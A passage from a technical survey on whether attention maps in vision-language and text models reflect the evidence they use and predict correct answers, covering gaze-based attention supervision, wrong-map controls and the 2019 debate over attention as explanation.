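Coverage was high among wrong answers too. The criterion is lenient in that any of the model's 36 layers can satisfy it. But when a question had several targets, requiring the same layer to cover all of them reduced the number of covered wrong answers by only one per model. The pattern also held for questions about the spatial relation between two objects.

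Models can make such errors when learned associations outweigh what is in the image. In *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) altered pictures of familiar things, such as by giving a dog a fifth leg or an Adidas logo a fourth stripe. Five leading VLMs of the time identified and counted everything correctly in the unaltered pictures. On the altered ones, their average accuracy was 17%, and about 76% of their answers matched the familiar number. A model that answers "four" because dogs have four legs can make this mistake no matter which part of the image it attends to.

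### Highlighting the regions a model attends to

If a model has located the evidence but makes too little use of it, emphasising that evidence in the image should help. *Seeing but Not Believing* tested this without further training. The method runs the model once and averages the attention from the layers that best locate evidence. After cleaning and blurring, the result is a mask ẽ, which the method uses to darken the rest of the image:

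new pixel = (α + (1 − α) ẽ) × old pixel

In the experiments, α is 0.5, so a pixel keeps its full brightness where ẽ is 1 and half of it where ẽ is 0. The model then answers from the new image.

The share of answers that exactly matched the key rose by an average of 5.67 percentage points across eight VLMs and four benchmarks that require reading text in photographs, documents, receipts and infographics. Simply telling the models to attend to the visual evidence changed that share by between −0.6 and +0.8 points.

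For half of the models, the researchers highlighted the images using attention from a different model, Qwen2.5-VL, because the software for LLaVA-NeXT and InternVL3.5 ran into memory problems when extracting attention. The largest gain, 11.1 points for the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-NeXT, therefore shows that this model benefits from highlighting, not that it had located the evidence itself. The four Qwen and Gemma models, which used their own attention, gained 5.5 points on average.

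Those gains support the idea that some errors arise after a model has located the evidence. They don't show how many errors arise this way, because darkening the background could also help by removing distractions. In the experiment with altered pictures, Vo, Dang and their co-authors raised accuracy by 21 points just by masking the background. The main comparison in *Seeing but Not Believing* has no version that highlights a random area, which would have helped to separate the two effects.

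The choice of layers strongly affects any test of agreement in these models. In the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL, attention from the selected layers separated evidence from other cells with an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.57 for attention averaged over all layers.

### Sharp attention

People sometimes trust an answer more when the heatmap has a single clear focus. Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models*, tested whether this trust is justified in LLaVA-1.5, PaliGemma and Qwen2-VL, models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. They averaged each layer's attention over heads and answer tokens, then rescaled it to sum to one over the image.

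They measured sharpness in two ways. One was entropy, which is low when attention is concentrated. For the other, they kept the cells that hold the top 30% of the attention, joined neighbouring cells into clusters, and counted the clusters beyond the first, so a map with one cluster scores 0.

The test used 3,090 questions. Of these, 1,000 came from POPE, a benchmark that asks whether an object is present in an image. Another 2,000 concerned counting and spatial relations, and 90 were open-ended. The results were:

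| Measure | Correlation with correctness | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Extra clusters | 0.001 | −0.034 to 0.036 |
| Entropy | −0.012 | −0.047 to 0.024 |

The intervals rule out any correlation stronger than about 0.05 between attention sharpness and accuracy in this mix of questions, so sharpness is of no practical use here for judging whether an answer is right.

Neither measure depends on where the attention falls, so the result does not show that agreement is equally uninformative. A map with all its weight on the wrong object has the same entropy as one with all its weight on the right object. In one example, PaliGemma's attention was concentrated on a dog, but the model wrongly answered "No" when asked whether the dog was wearing a collar. The evidence is around the dog's neck, and the two measures cannot show whether the attention was there.

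A sharp map isn't always desirable either. For an image with three baseball players, LLaVA-1.5's attention formed three clusters, which suits a counting question, but the model answered "Four" with 92% probability. When a POPE question is about an object that isn't in the image, there is no correct region to focus on.

Mann and colleagues also inspected LLaVA-1.5's answers by hand. In about 15% of the errors they sampled, attention was sharp and on the relevant object. In about 22% of correct answers it was scattered, mostly because the question was about the whole scene, such as whether it was a rainy day. They use these cases to explain the zero correlation. But the other 85% of errors lacked sharp, relevant attention, and without the corresponding share for correct answers, the figure cannot show whether well-placed attention makes an error less likely.

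The pooled result also hides a difference between the models. In PaliGemma, the best set of attention features explained 8% of the variance in correctness (a correlation of about 0.28), while in the other two models it explained less than 1%. Some of PaliGemma's advantage may be due to chance, since the 8% is the best result from several attempts.

### Predicting correct answers from a model's internal states

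A classifier can use patterns that a single measure of sharpness doesn't capture. Mann and colleagues first gave a classifier 11 summary features of the attention, and it predicted correctness with 52% to 55% accuracy, close to chance. They then trained a neural network on LLaVA-1.5's complete attention maps from all 32 layers, or 18,432 numbers per question. This network could use the location of the attention as well as its sharpness.

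The table compares it with other predictors on POPE. AUROC here measures how well each predictor separates correct answers from wrong ones, not evidence cells from other cells. A hidden state is the vector that one layer passes to the next.

| Predictor for LLaVA-1.5 | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Number of clusters | 0.501 |
| Entropy | 0.504 |
| Linear classifier on the final hidden state | 0.620 |
| Neural network on all attention maps | 0.725 |
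| Agreement among ten sampled answers | 0.784 |
| Classifier on the hidden state of the best layer | 0.956 |

The score of 0.725 shows that attention maps contain some information about correctness that sharpness does not capture. The network may have learned to recognise well-placed attention, or only the kinds of image that tend to be difficult.

A hidden state can predict correctness better than attention can, which is unsurprising because the hidden state combines what attention has retrieved from the image with the results of the model's other computations, including those that determine the answer. But the advantage depends on the layer and the model. A linear classifier on LLaVA-1.5's final hidden state did worse than the attention network, and PaliGemma's best layer reached only 0.738.

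Mann and colleagues also masked the 30% of image patches that received the most attention. Accuracy fell by 8.2 percentage points in LLaVA-1.5 and 11.3 points in PaliGemma, and they conclude that attention is causally necessary. The test shows that the attended patches contain useful information. But unlike Wang and colleagues, they report no comparison with masking an equal area elsewhere, so some of the drop may have occurred whichever 30% of the image was masked.

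All three models date from 2023 and 2024, and Mann and colleagues say that attention and correctness may be more closely linked in larger models. No second study has confirmed the result. *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* (Mann, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports the same two coefficients and confidence intervals, but from the same three models and 3,090 questions, so it is not independent confirmation.

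Attention also predicted correctness less well than hidden states on questions that require outside knowledge. In *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026) asked four VLMs questions such as where an insect in a photograph is native to. They first checked whether the model recognised the insect, then used its internal states to predict whether it would answer correctly.

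The average area under the precision-recall curve was 62.7 for predictions from hidden states, 50.5 for predictions from attention, and 29.6 for random predictions. The chance level for this measure is roughly the share of correct answers. Combining attention with hidden states gave 55.3, which is worse than hidden states alone. But the attention features covered only the weights between the last few tokens of the prompt and included no heatmap over the image, so the result is little evidence of whether visual attention predicts correctness.

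The same experiment helps to explain why visual attention might be a weak predictor. In both datasets, each of the four models recognised the subject but still answered incorrectly on at least half of all questions. In most of these cases, the model also failed when the question named the subject. One model, for example, recognised a pale tussock moth but placed its native range on the east coast of North America instead of in Asia and Europe, an error that better attention to the moth would not have corrected.

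### Attention to the image as a whole

The total attention the image receives can be more informative than how sharply the model distributes it. In *The Illusion of Grounding*, Basavaraj and Chandel (2026) gave four VLMs 2,000 questions about images, each with a document that contradicted the image. The document might name a different animal from the one in the photograph.

Depending on the model, between 35% and 70% of the answers followed the document. For each question, Basavaraj and Chandel compared the attention from the last prompt token to the image with its attention to the text after the image, and calculated the image's share. A low share was associated with the document's false answer in all four models, with an AUROC between 0.69 and 0.77. Mann and colleagues' sharpness measures could not have detected this, because rescaling each map to sum to one over the image removes differences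 in the total attention to the image.

These errors may have causes other than attention, and Basavaraj and Chandel draw no causal conclusion. They built pairs of questions in which the image and the document swapped claims. In 28% to 41% of the pairs, the model gave the same answer both times, so it followed the document once and the image once. A preference for that answer explains these cases better than a preference for either source.

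### Better-placed attention in correct answers

Two studies from 2026 found that attention to the relevant object was higher when the model did well. *Large Vision-Language Models Get Lost in Attention* (2026) compared 100 correct and 100 incorrect answers on POPE. It measured what share of the interaction that attention creates between image patches involves the relevant object. That share averaged 13.1% for correct answers and 4.2% for incorrect ones.

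The difference is large, but object size could explain some of it. If attention were spread evenly, an object covering 13% of the image would receive about three times as much attention as one covering 4%, and small objects are also easier to miss. *Encoded but Unused* uses a density score designed to avoid this problem.

Sun and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.28 between agreement and performance in a version of InternVL2-8B that they trained with information-regularised attention. This method adds random noise to the image tokens' value vectors, only during training, to stop irrelevant visual details from reaching later layers. The noise is strongest for tokens that receive little attention from the text, especially when attention is spread widely.

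The model described objects in photographs from RefCOCOg, a dataset with a box around each object. Sun and colleagues used soft Dice to measure how much the model's attention overlapped the box, and scored each description by CIDEr, which measures how closely its wording matches human descriptions. The two scores were positively correlated, though less strongly in a model with ordinary fine-tuning.

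A correlation of 0.28 accounts for about 8% of the variance in the ranks. The correlation also concerns the wording of descriptions, so it may not apply to the accuracy of answers. As with POPE, object size could contribute to the correlation, since a large object is easier to describe and a slightly misplaced map still overlaps with most of its box.

Sun and colleagues interpret the higher correlation as a sign that their method's gains come from better attention. But a correlation within one model cannot show why that model outperforms another. The gains were also uneven. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, the method raised InternVL2's score from 45.1 to 45.7 on MMMU, a benchmark of university-level questions, but lowered it from 60.2 to 58.8 on MMStar, a test of general visual understanding.

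### Easy and hard questions

Question difficulty can produce a correlation of this size even if attention has no effect on the answers. Suppose a model answers 100 easy and 100 hard questions. It gets 90% of the easy questions right and has high agreement on 80% of them. It gets 40% of the hard questions right and has high agreement on 30% of them. Within each group, agreement and correctness are independent.

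| Questions | Correct with high agreement | Correct with low agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 72 of 80 (90%) | 18 of 20 (90%) |
| Hard | 12 of 30 (40%) | 28 of 70 (40%) |
| All | 84 of 110 (76%) | 46 of 90 (51%) |

Across all 200 questions, the model is right 76% of the time when agreement is high and 51% when it is low. The correlation is 0.26, higher than nearly all of the model correlations in the table from Chen and colleagues, even though moving the attention to the right place would not change any of the answers.

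Mixing different kinds of question can also hide a real relation. Suppose that, for 100 questions about single objects, the model is right on 48 of 80 with sharp attention (60%) and 8 of 20 with diffuse attention (40%). For 100 questions about whole scenes, which are easier and need less focus, it is right on 19 of 20 with sharp attention (95%) and 60 of 80 with diffuse attention (75%). Accuracy is 20 percentage points higher with sharp attention in both groups. Over all 200 questions, however, the model is right 67% of the time with sharp attention and 68% with diffuse.

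Mann and colleagues' 3,090 questions cover counting, spatial relations and the presence of objects, so the near-zero correlations across all of them could conceal correlations within individual types. Basavaraj and Chandel found opposite trends between and within groups of questions. When the document contradicted the image, three of the four models attended slightly more to the image than when the document was correct, but answered much less accurately. Among the questions with a contradictory document, though, answers were more often correct when attention to the image was higher.

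A researcher can reduce the problem by comparing questions of the same type with evidence of similar size, or by adding question type and evidence size to a regression. The researcher can also use other models' accuracy on the same question as a measure of difficulty. None of these methods fully captures how hard a question is for the model under test.

A stronger design compares correct and wrong answers to the same question. Chen and colleagues' human data allow this comparison, because 934 of their 1,422 questions received both correct and incorrect answers. On query steps, AiR-E averaged 4.17 for viewers who answered correctly and 2.03 for those who did not, although these averages probably also include questions that everyone answered correctly. Centre bias is unlikely to explain the gap, since the average gaze maps of the two groups correlated at 0.997.

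Sampling several answers to each question is often not enough to compare a model's attention on correct and wrong answers. The attention weights at the last token of the prompt are fixed before the model chooses its first word, so a correct and a wrong sample share the same map unless the model writes out its reasoning first and the researcher measures attention during that reasoning. Repeated training runs avoid this problem because each run has its own attention map and answer for every question. Sood and colleagues kept nine runs of each of their five models, which would be enough to test whether the runs that answer a question correctly also attend to it in a more human-like way.

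## Experiments that change where a model attends

Researchers can also test the link between attention and accuracy by changing where a model attends and checking whether its answers improve. Training a model to attend where people look often raises its scores. But in several experiments, training with random or mismatched maps raised scores about as much as training with the correct ones, so better-placed attention cannot explain those gains.

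### Adding the reference map to the loss

To rule out question difficulty as the source of a correlation between attention and accuracy, researchers train the same architecture twice on the same questions and reward the model's attention for matching a reference map in only one run. If the two models' accuracy differs by more than it normally does between repeated runs, the extra reward caused the difference.

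Training minimises a quantity called the loss. With attention supervision, it usually has two parts:

L = L_task + λ Σᵢ hᵢ log(hᵢ / aᵢ)

The training loss is L_task, which penalises wrong answers, plus λ times the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the reference map h and the attention map a. When a softmax produces the attention weights, the gradient of the divergence with respect to the score sᵢ is aᵢ − hᵢ. Minimising the divergence therefore raises the scores of regions that receive less attention than in the reference map and lowers the scores of those that receive more. The model needs the reference map only during training. This loss specifies where the model should attend, whereas highlighting evidence in the image and information-regularised attention do not.

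Some studies swap a and h in the divergence, which changes the maps that training favours. Suppose people divide their attention between two of four regions, with a human map of (0.49, 0.49, 0.01, 0.01):

| Model's attention map | Usual divergence, Σ h log(h/a) | Swapped divergence, Σ a log(a/h) |
|---|---|---|
| One region only: (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01) | 1.57 | 0.62 |
| Uniform: (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) | 0.60 | 1.27 |

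The usual form mainly penalises a model for missing places where people looked, so the uniform map scores better. The swapped form mainly penalises attention to places where people did not look, which gives the better score to the map that covers only one of the two regions.

Besides moving attention, the extra term can change the features the model uses to answer, because its gradient flows back into the layers that compute the attention scores. It can also act as a regulariser, keeping the model from fitting its training data too closely. Either effect could raise accuracy even if where the model attends made no difference.

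### Early attention supervision in VQA

At first, there were too few human attention maps to train a VQA model. In *Exploring Human-Like Attention Supervision in Visual Question Answering*, Qiao, Dong and Xu (2018) therefore trained a separate network on the mouse-drawn maps of Das and colleagues. They used this network to generate human-like maps for all the questions in a larger VQA dataset. Supervising a VQA model with the generated maps improved both its attention and its answers.

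Chen and colleagues supervised each reasoning step separately, so that their models learned to attend to the relevant objects in order, and they also reported better attention and better task performance. In a more direct intervention, they replaced a model's attention with the correct attention. This leaves the rest of the model unchanged, so it avoids the side effects of training. But the later layers have learned to work with the weighted averages that the model's own attention produces. If correct attention brought little benefit, the reason might be that these layers had never received such input.

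MULAN (2023), a model from Sood and colleagues, gives a Transformer's attention layers predictions of how people attend to the image and the question. It reached 73.98% accuracy on the VQAv2 dataset. The predictions come from separate saliency models, so they also provide the network with extra information, and the score alone is not enough to tell how much their similarity to human attention helped.

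### Equal gains from the wrong regions

Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, tested whether such gains depend on the right regions. They used the VQA-CPv2 dataset, in which the common answers differ between training and test. For example, "no" is more frequent than "yes" in training but less frequent in the test. A model that has only learned the common training answers therefore does badly on the test.

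Two methods had raised accuracy on this dataset by 8 to 10 percentage points, apparently by making models rely on relevant regions. Neither acts on attention weights. Both use the sensitivity of an answer to a region, which is the sum of the gradients of the answer's probability with respect to the numbers in the region's vector:

S(answer, i) = Σ_d ∂P(answer) / ∂vᵢ,d

Human Importance Aware Network Tuning (HINT) penalises a model when it ranks regions by sensitivity in a different order from a human map. Self-critical reasoning (SCR) penalises a model when the correct answer is more sensitive to an unimportant region than to an important one. It also penalises the model when the region that matters most for the correct answer matters even more for a wrong answer.

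Shrestha and colleagues applied both methods to UpDn, the VQA model with attention over object boxes, and varied the regions they marked as important. The table gives the average test accuracy over five runs. UpDn without either method reached 40.1%.

| Regions marked as important | HINT | SCR |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant, according to people | 48.2% | 49.1% |
| Irrelevant (importance reversed) | 48.0% | 49.2% |
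| Random, fixed throughout training | 48.1% | 49.1% |
| Random, redrawn in every pass through the data | 48.1% | 49.2% |

The differences between the four versions of each method were not statistically significant. The versions also tended to get the same questions right. HINT with relevant regions and HINT with irrelevant regions were both right or both wrong on 89.7% of the test questions.

Shrestha and colleagues attribute the gains to regularisation, which makes the model forget the common answers it learned in training. HINT with relevant regions lowered accuracy on the training questions from 84.0% to 73.9%. Nearly all the improvement on the test came from yes-or-no questions, where accuracy rose from 41.1% to 65.2%. On number questions it rose only from 12.0% to 13.8%, although counting depends heavily on finding the right objects. On VQAv2, where the common answers are the same in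 training and test, HINT lowered accuracy from 64.4% to 61.3%.

To test this explanation, they replaced both methods with a loss term that uses no image regions. The term trains the model to give every possible answer a score of zero, so it penalises the model whether its answer is right or wrong. Accuracy on VQA-CPv2 rose to 48.9% when they applied the term to 1% of the training data.

The experiment is strong evidence that earlier researchers misread these gains. It is weaker evidence that relying on the right regions is useless, because HINT hardly made the model rely on them. When HINT used relevant regions, the rank correlation between the model's sensitivities and the human maps rose from 0.01 to 0.10. A larger change might have affected accuracy.

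### What a wrong-map control can establish

Training with deliberately wrong maps is now the obvious control for any study of attention supervision. The best wrong maps are human maps from other images or questions. They are as sharp as the right ones and have the same centre bias, so only their relation to the question is lost. A uniform map is a poorer control because it also forces the model to spread its attention.

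Without a control trained on wrong maps, a gain over ordinary training shows that the extra term helped, but not that better-placed attention did. If wrong maps help as much as right ones, the gain came from something other than where the model attends. If right maps help more, their content matters, but they may have helped by teaching earlier layers which features are important rather than through the attention weights themselves. To separate these two routes, researchers would have to change only the attention weights in a trained model.

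### Tests that models can pass without the evidence

A wrong-map control is only as informative as the test used to compare the models. Reich and Schultz (2024), in *On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA*, argue that a correct answer should require both good grounding, meaning reliance on the relevant objects, and correct reasoning. In a test that enforces this, models would almost never answer correctly with bad grounding. They checked four tests with changed answer frequencies, using an earlier measure from Reich and colleagues that removes relevant or irrelevant objects and records whether the answer changes.

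None of the tests came close. On GQA-CP-large, UpDn answered 44.6% of questions correctly, but about two thirds of those answers were badly grounded. The share was similar for LXMERT, a pretrained Transformer. On VQA-CPv2, the test that Shrestha and colleagues used, UpDn answered 14.2% of questions correctly with good grounding and 36.2% correctly with bad grounding.

This supports the view that a higher score on VQA-CPv2 does not demonstrate better grounding. But it also limits what we can conclude from the random regions. If models can answer so many questions without relying on the evidence, a method that does improve grounding may raise the score only slightly. Reich and Schultz's argument also implies that better grounding may not raise accuracy at all if the reasoning remains faulty.

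Poor input can hide a benefit too, as Reich and Schultz (2024) show in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*. Object detectors miss objects or mislabel them. If the detector has labelled a cow as something else, training the model to attend to the cow's box teaches it little about cows. The model's input contained all the relevant information for only 26% to 27% of the test questions they examined. The usual method, which marks boxes as relevant if they overlap enough with the annotated region, selected 5.4 objects per question on average, compared with 2.6 when the objects' names and attributes also had to match.

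They therefore corrected the objects in the training data, though not in the test data, and reported separate results for test questions with complete information. One of the methods they tested, AttAlign, adds a loss directly on the attention weights, using cosine similarity instead of a divergence. The table gives UpDn's accuracy on questions with changed answer frequencies:

| Objects in training | Attention loss | All questions | Questions with complete information |
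|---|---|---|---|
| As detected | None | 43.18% | 55.92% |
| As detected | Boxes matched by location | 42.30% | 55.25% |
| Corrected | None | 45.40% | 62.54% |
| Corrected | Boxes matched by location | 46.30% | 63.99% |
| Corrected | Boxes matched by location and content | 46.84% | 66.17% |

Under the usual conditions, the attention loss slightly lowered accuracy. With corrected training data and properly matched boxes, it raised accuracy by 3.6 percentage points on questions with complete information and by 1.4 points overall. Matching boxes by location alone includes many irrelevant objects, so the last two rows are a partial control for wrong maps. The less accurate maps raised accuracy by only 1.5 points on questions with complete information, which suggests that the choice of objects mattered.

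The benefit was smaller when the common answers were the same in training and test. In that setting, the loss with properly matched boxes raised scores by 1.3 points on questions with complete information but lowered them by 0.4 points over all questions. Attention supervision may therefore help mainly when a model cannot rely on the answers that were common in training.

### Gaze training on first-person video

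Among three recent studies that train models with gaze, only the one by Sarch and colleagues includes a control with mismatched human gaze. The other two report larger gains but have weaker controls.

In *Gaze-VLM*, Pani and Yang (2025) used about 33 hours of first-person video with recordings of the camera wearers' gaze. Their models either described the current activity or, given five seconds of video, predicted what the wearer would do in the next two seconds. People often look at an object before reaching for it, so gaze should be especially useful for prediction.

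The researchers added an attention block between the image encoder and the language model and trained it with the swapped divergence. Each reference map combined the gaze points from the previous 200 milliseconds, shifted to follow the movement of the image. They discarded a gaze point if the scene had changed too much since that point was recorded.

Training raised the share of the model's ten most-attended image patches that fell within the human gaze map from 42% to 68%. Task scores rose in all five VLMs, by 0.089 to 0.105 for predictions and by 0.049 to 0.069 for current activities. These scores measure how closely the model's description matches the meaning of one written by GPT-4V, with 1 for identical meanings, so they are not shares of correct answers.

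For one of the VLMs, OpenFlamingo, several variants help to narrow down the cause:

| Training of OpenFlamingo | Prediction score |
|---|---|
| Original model | 0.6525 |
| Additional attention layers, no gaze loss | 0.6701 |
| Gaze drawn onto the training images, no gaze loss | 0.6873 |
| Gaze loss, one gaze point per frame | 0.6512 |
| Gaze loss, points combined over 200 milliseconds | 0.7505 |

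The additional layers account for little of the gain. The variant with one gaze point per frame used the same kind of loss and brought no improvement, which is also evidence against a pure regularisation effect. But a map made from one point is both noisier and more concentrated than a combined map, and the swapped divergence heavily penalises attention outside such a small area, which could cancel out a benefit. Training on gaze from other videos would have kept the shape of the maps and changed only their relation to the scene.

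The benefit depended strongly on the task. When the models described a single still image, the gaze loss raised the score only from 0.6897 to 0.7014. Pani and Yang also report that the number of descriptions flagged for invented objects or actions fell from 41 to 28 out of 200. If the two sets were independent samples, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 8% of the time.

### Gaze training for robots

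*Gaze-Regularized Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (Pani and Yang, 2026) applied the idea to models that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Robot datasets rarely include gaze, so the reference maps came from GLC, a network that predicts gaze from short video clips. The loss used the divergence in its usual direction and acted on the last layer in which the instruction attends to the image.

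The ten most-attended patches covered 19% of the predicted gaze before this training and 51% after it. These figures are not comparable with the 42% and 68% for first-person video, which count patches instead of gaze. Average success on four sets of simulated tasks rose from 82.0% to 90.8%. One of the four, LIBERO-Spatial, asks the robot to pick up a bowl from ten different places, and Pani and Yang used it to compare reference maps from different sources:

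| Reference map in the loss | Success on LIBERO-Spatial |
|---|---|
| None | 85.9% |
| Gaze predicted by GLC | 95.5% |
| Gaze predicted by GLC after further training on recorded gaze | 94.8% |
| Gaze predicted by DeepGaze from single frames | 86.3% |
| Uniform map | 57.1% |

The failure of the uniform map mostly shows that forcing a robot to attend to everything equally is harmful, though Pani and Yang take it as evidence that only structured gaze helps. DeepGaze is the more useful comparison because it also highlights particular places, yet it brought almost no gain. Training on just any concentrated map therefore seems unlikely to help. But DeepGaze maps may differ from GLC maps in sharpness as well as position, so this comparison is not equivalent to shuffling the maps.

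The gain also varied widely with the bowl's position. Success rose from 50% to 100% when the bowl was next to the plate and from 70.3% to 100% when it was on a wooden cabinet. These two positions account for more than 80% of the net gain. Success did not change at four positions and fell at two others. With the bowl next to the plate, even the uniform map raised success to 70.7%, so part of this improvement, the largest of any position, may have been unrelated to where people look.

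Training the model to imitate human gaze more closely gave worse results. The 90.8% average came from the weakest setting, with λ at 0.001. At 0.01 the average was 82.2%, about the same as without gaze, and at 10 it fell to 41.6%. A strong gaze term probably makes it harder for the model to attend to things it needs but people do not look at.

### Learning to reason from human gaze

The November 2026 study by Sarch and colleagues isolates the contribution of gaze most clearly, although it supervises the image coordinates a model writes while reasoning, not its attention weights. The researchers tracked the eyes of 58 people during 7,109 trials involving charts, counting and visual search. A larger VLM then wrote example solutions with coordinates for each reasoning step, under different rules for using the recorded gaze. The researchers discarded solutions with wrong answers or faulty reasoning,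 fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B on the rest, and trained most of the resulting versions further with reinforcement learning that did not use gaze.

The table shows accuracy over six benchmarks and gaze alignment, which measures in bits how closely the written coordinates match human gaze. Predicting one half of a person's fixations from the other half gives an alignment of 1.97 bits.

| Training examples | Accuracy, fine-tuned | Alignment, fine-tuned | Accuracy after reinforcement learning | Alignment after reinforcement learning |
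|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 55.5% | 0.46 | – | – |
| Solutions without gaze | 64.2% | 0.71 | 68.8% | 0.99 |
| Raw gaze with people's spoken comments | 50.2% | 0.96 | 63.3% | 1.02 |
| A reasoning step for every fixation | 55.9% | 1.04 | 65.3% | 1.03 |
| The same, with gaze shuffled between examples | 55.8% | 0.01 | – | – |
| Selected fixations only | 62.8% | 0.82 | 67.3% | 0.99 |
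| Gaze as a hint | 65.3% | 0.84 | 68.8% | 1.15 |
| The same, with shuffled gaze | 63.4% | 0.68 | – | – |

When every fixation needed a reasoning step, shuffling the gaze data removed almost all of the model's alignment with where people look but left its accuracy unchanged. The requirement itself reduced accuracy, with the versions trained on real and shuffled gaze both scoring more than 8 percentage points below the one trained without gaze. Sarch and colleagues found that the model trained on every fixation often re-examined the same places, and its reasoning became confused and got stuck in loops.

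Gaze did seem to help when the larger VLM could treat it as a hint, leaving out fixations and adding other locations. The resulting version scored 9.8 points higher than the original model. But solutions written without gaze already produced a gain of 8.7 points, so gaze can account for only about 1.1 points. The version with real gaze scored 1.9 points higher than the one with shuffled gaze. Misleading hints may explain part of that larger difference, since the shuffled version was slightly less accurate than the one without gaze.

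This shuffled control is also milder than it looks, because the larger VLM was instructed to follow the image whenever it disagreed with the fixations and could therefore ignore many of the wrong points. That probably explains why alignment remained at 0.68, close to the 0.71 without gaze. The reported standard errors of about 0.2 points for the main versions come from repeating the evaluation, not the training, so differences of 1 or 2 points could partly reflect variation between training runs.

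After reinforcement learning, the versions trained with and without human gaze hints were both 68.8% accurate. The gaze version still had higher alignment, and its reasoning matched the images better. In a sample of 1,500 questions, 74.9% of the claims in its reasoning were both supported by the image and paired with a coordinate on or near the right object, compared with 70.5% for the version without gaze.

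## The dispute over attention as explanation in text models

A link between attention and accuracy does little to explain how a model works unless attention weights show what the model relied on. Researchers first tested this assumption on text classifiers, where deleting a word or changing a weight is easy. Three papers from 2019 found cases in which using very different weights or removing heavily weighted inputs barely changed the output. Researchers, including those who wrote these papers, disagree about how far this discredits attention as an explanation, partly because they expect different things from one.

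### Importance scores and alternative heatmaps

*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) sets two conditions for attention to count as a faithful explanation. The weights should agree with other measures of how important each word is, and different weights should lead to a different output.

In their models, an encoder turned each word into a hidden vector, and a final layer predicted the answer from the attention-weighted average of these vectors. The main encoder was a bidirectional LSTM, which reads the text in both directions, so each word's vector can contain information from every other word. For comparison, they used a simple encoder that processes each word separately.

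They measured importance in two ways. The gradient shows how strongly the output responds to a small change in a word, with the attention weights held fixed. Leave-one-out deletes the word and records how much the output changes. They compared each measure with the attention weights by Kendall's rank correlation:

τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

C is the number of word pairs that both rankings put in the same order, and D is the number they put in opposite orders. The table gives average correlations for some of the datasets, with a range where the classes differed:

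| Dataset | Task | Gradient, LSTM | Leave-one-out, LSTM | Gradient, simple encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | Sentiment of sentences | 0.38–0.40 | 0.33–0.34 | 0.69 |
| IMDB | Sentiment of film reviews | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| 20 Newsgroups | Baseball or hockey | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Diabetes | Diagnosis from hospital records | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.68 |
| CNN | Questions about news articles | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
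| bAbI, task 2 | Questions that need two facts | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.84 |

On IMDB, a correlation of 0.37 means that attention and the gradient agree on the order of about 69% of word pairs, compared with 50% by chance. With the simple encoder, they agree on about 83%. The difference suggests that much of the mismatch arises because the LSTM mixes information between words before attention weights them.

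Jain and Wallace then changed the attention weights in trained models. For each text they shuffled the weights 100 times and recorded the median change in output. Many outputs barely changed, even when the original attention was concentrated on a few words. They also searched for adversarial weights, which differ as much as possible from the original ones while changing the output by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). The search often found weights whose Jensen-Shannon divergence from the original ones was close to the maximum of 0.69 (using natural logarithms).

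For example, the model gave a negative film review a 0.01 probability of being positive, with its attention on "waste". The probability was still 0.01 when adversarial weights concentrated attention on "was". Jain and Wallace argue that the two words cannot both be responsible for the prediction, so a heatmap that highlights either one is misleading.

The Diabetes data were an exception. When the model predicted that a patient had diabetes, shuffling the weights often changed the output considerably, probably because a few words in the record are almost enough to diagnose the disease.

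It is hard to judge attention from the correlations, because gradients and leave-one-out scores don't definitively show what a model used either. Kendall's coefficient also counts every pair of words, so hundreds of irrelevant words in a long text can hide agreement about the few that matter. Jain and Wallace acknowledge both problems, but point out that gradients and leave-one-out scores generally agreed with each other much better than either did with attention. They also concede that the model's own attention component might be unlikely to produce the adversarial weights.

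### Removing inputs until the decision changes

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) held attention to a lower standard. They asked only whether the weights rank the hidden vectors by importance, regardless of how the encoder produced those vectors from words.

Their models sorted questions from Yahoo Answers into ten topics and predicted the ratings of IMDB, Amazon and Yelp reviews on five- or ten-point scales. Some models attended to all words at once. Others attended first to the words in each sentence and then to the sentences, and the researchers tested only the sentence weights in these models. To remove an input, they set its weight to zero, rescaled the remaining weights to sum to one, and reran the final layer.

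In the sentence-level model with a recurrent encoder, removing the most heavily weighted sentence changed the predicted topic of 9.2% of Yahoo texts, while removing a random other sentence changed it for 1.8%. The weights therefore carry some information about importance, but for about 90% of the texts neither removal changed the prediction. Serrano and Smith suggest that a text often has several sentences that are each enough to indicate its topic.

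They next removed inputs one at a time until the decision changed. If a ranking is good, the decision should change after only a few removals. They compared the attention ranking with three others: a random order, the order given by the gradient of the output with respect to each attention weight, and the order given by the product of that gradient and the weight.

Ranking inputs by attention usually worked better than ranking them randomly but worse than ranking them by gradient. In 10 of the 16 models with an encoder, the gradient ranking produced a smaller set of decisive inputs than the attention ranking for more than half of the test texts. In all 16, it produced a smaller set at least 1.6 times as often as a larger one.

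Part of the gradient's advantage comes from its sign, which attention weights lack. Suppose a model classifies a review as positive when the weighted average of its sentence scores is above zero:

| Sentence | Attention weight | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | −1 |
| B | 0.3 | 3 |
| C | 0.2 | 1 |

The average is 0.6, so the review counts as positive. Removing A, the sentence with the largest weight, raises the average to 2.2 because A was evidence against the decision. Removing B as well leaves only C, with a score of 1, so the decision stands. The gradient with respect to each weight is that sentence's score, so ranking by gradient puts B first. Removing B alone lowers the average to −0.43 and changes the decision. The attention weights show how much each sentence counts in the average, but they are a poor guide to which sentence supports the decision.

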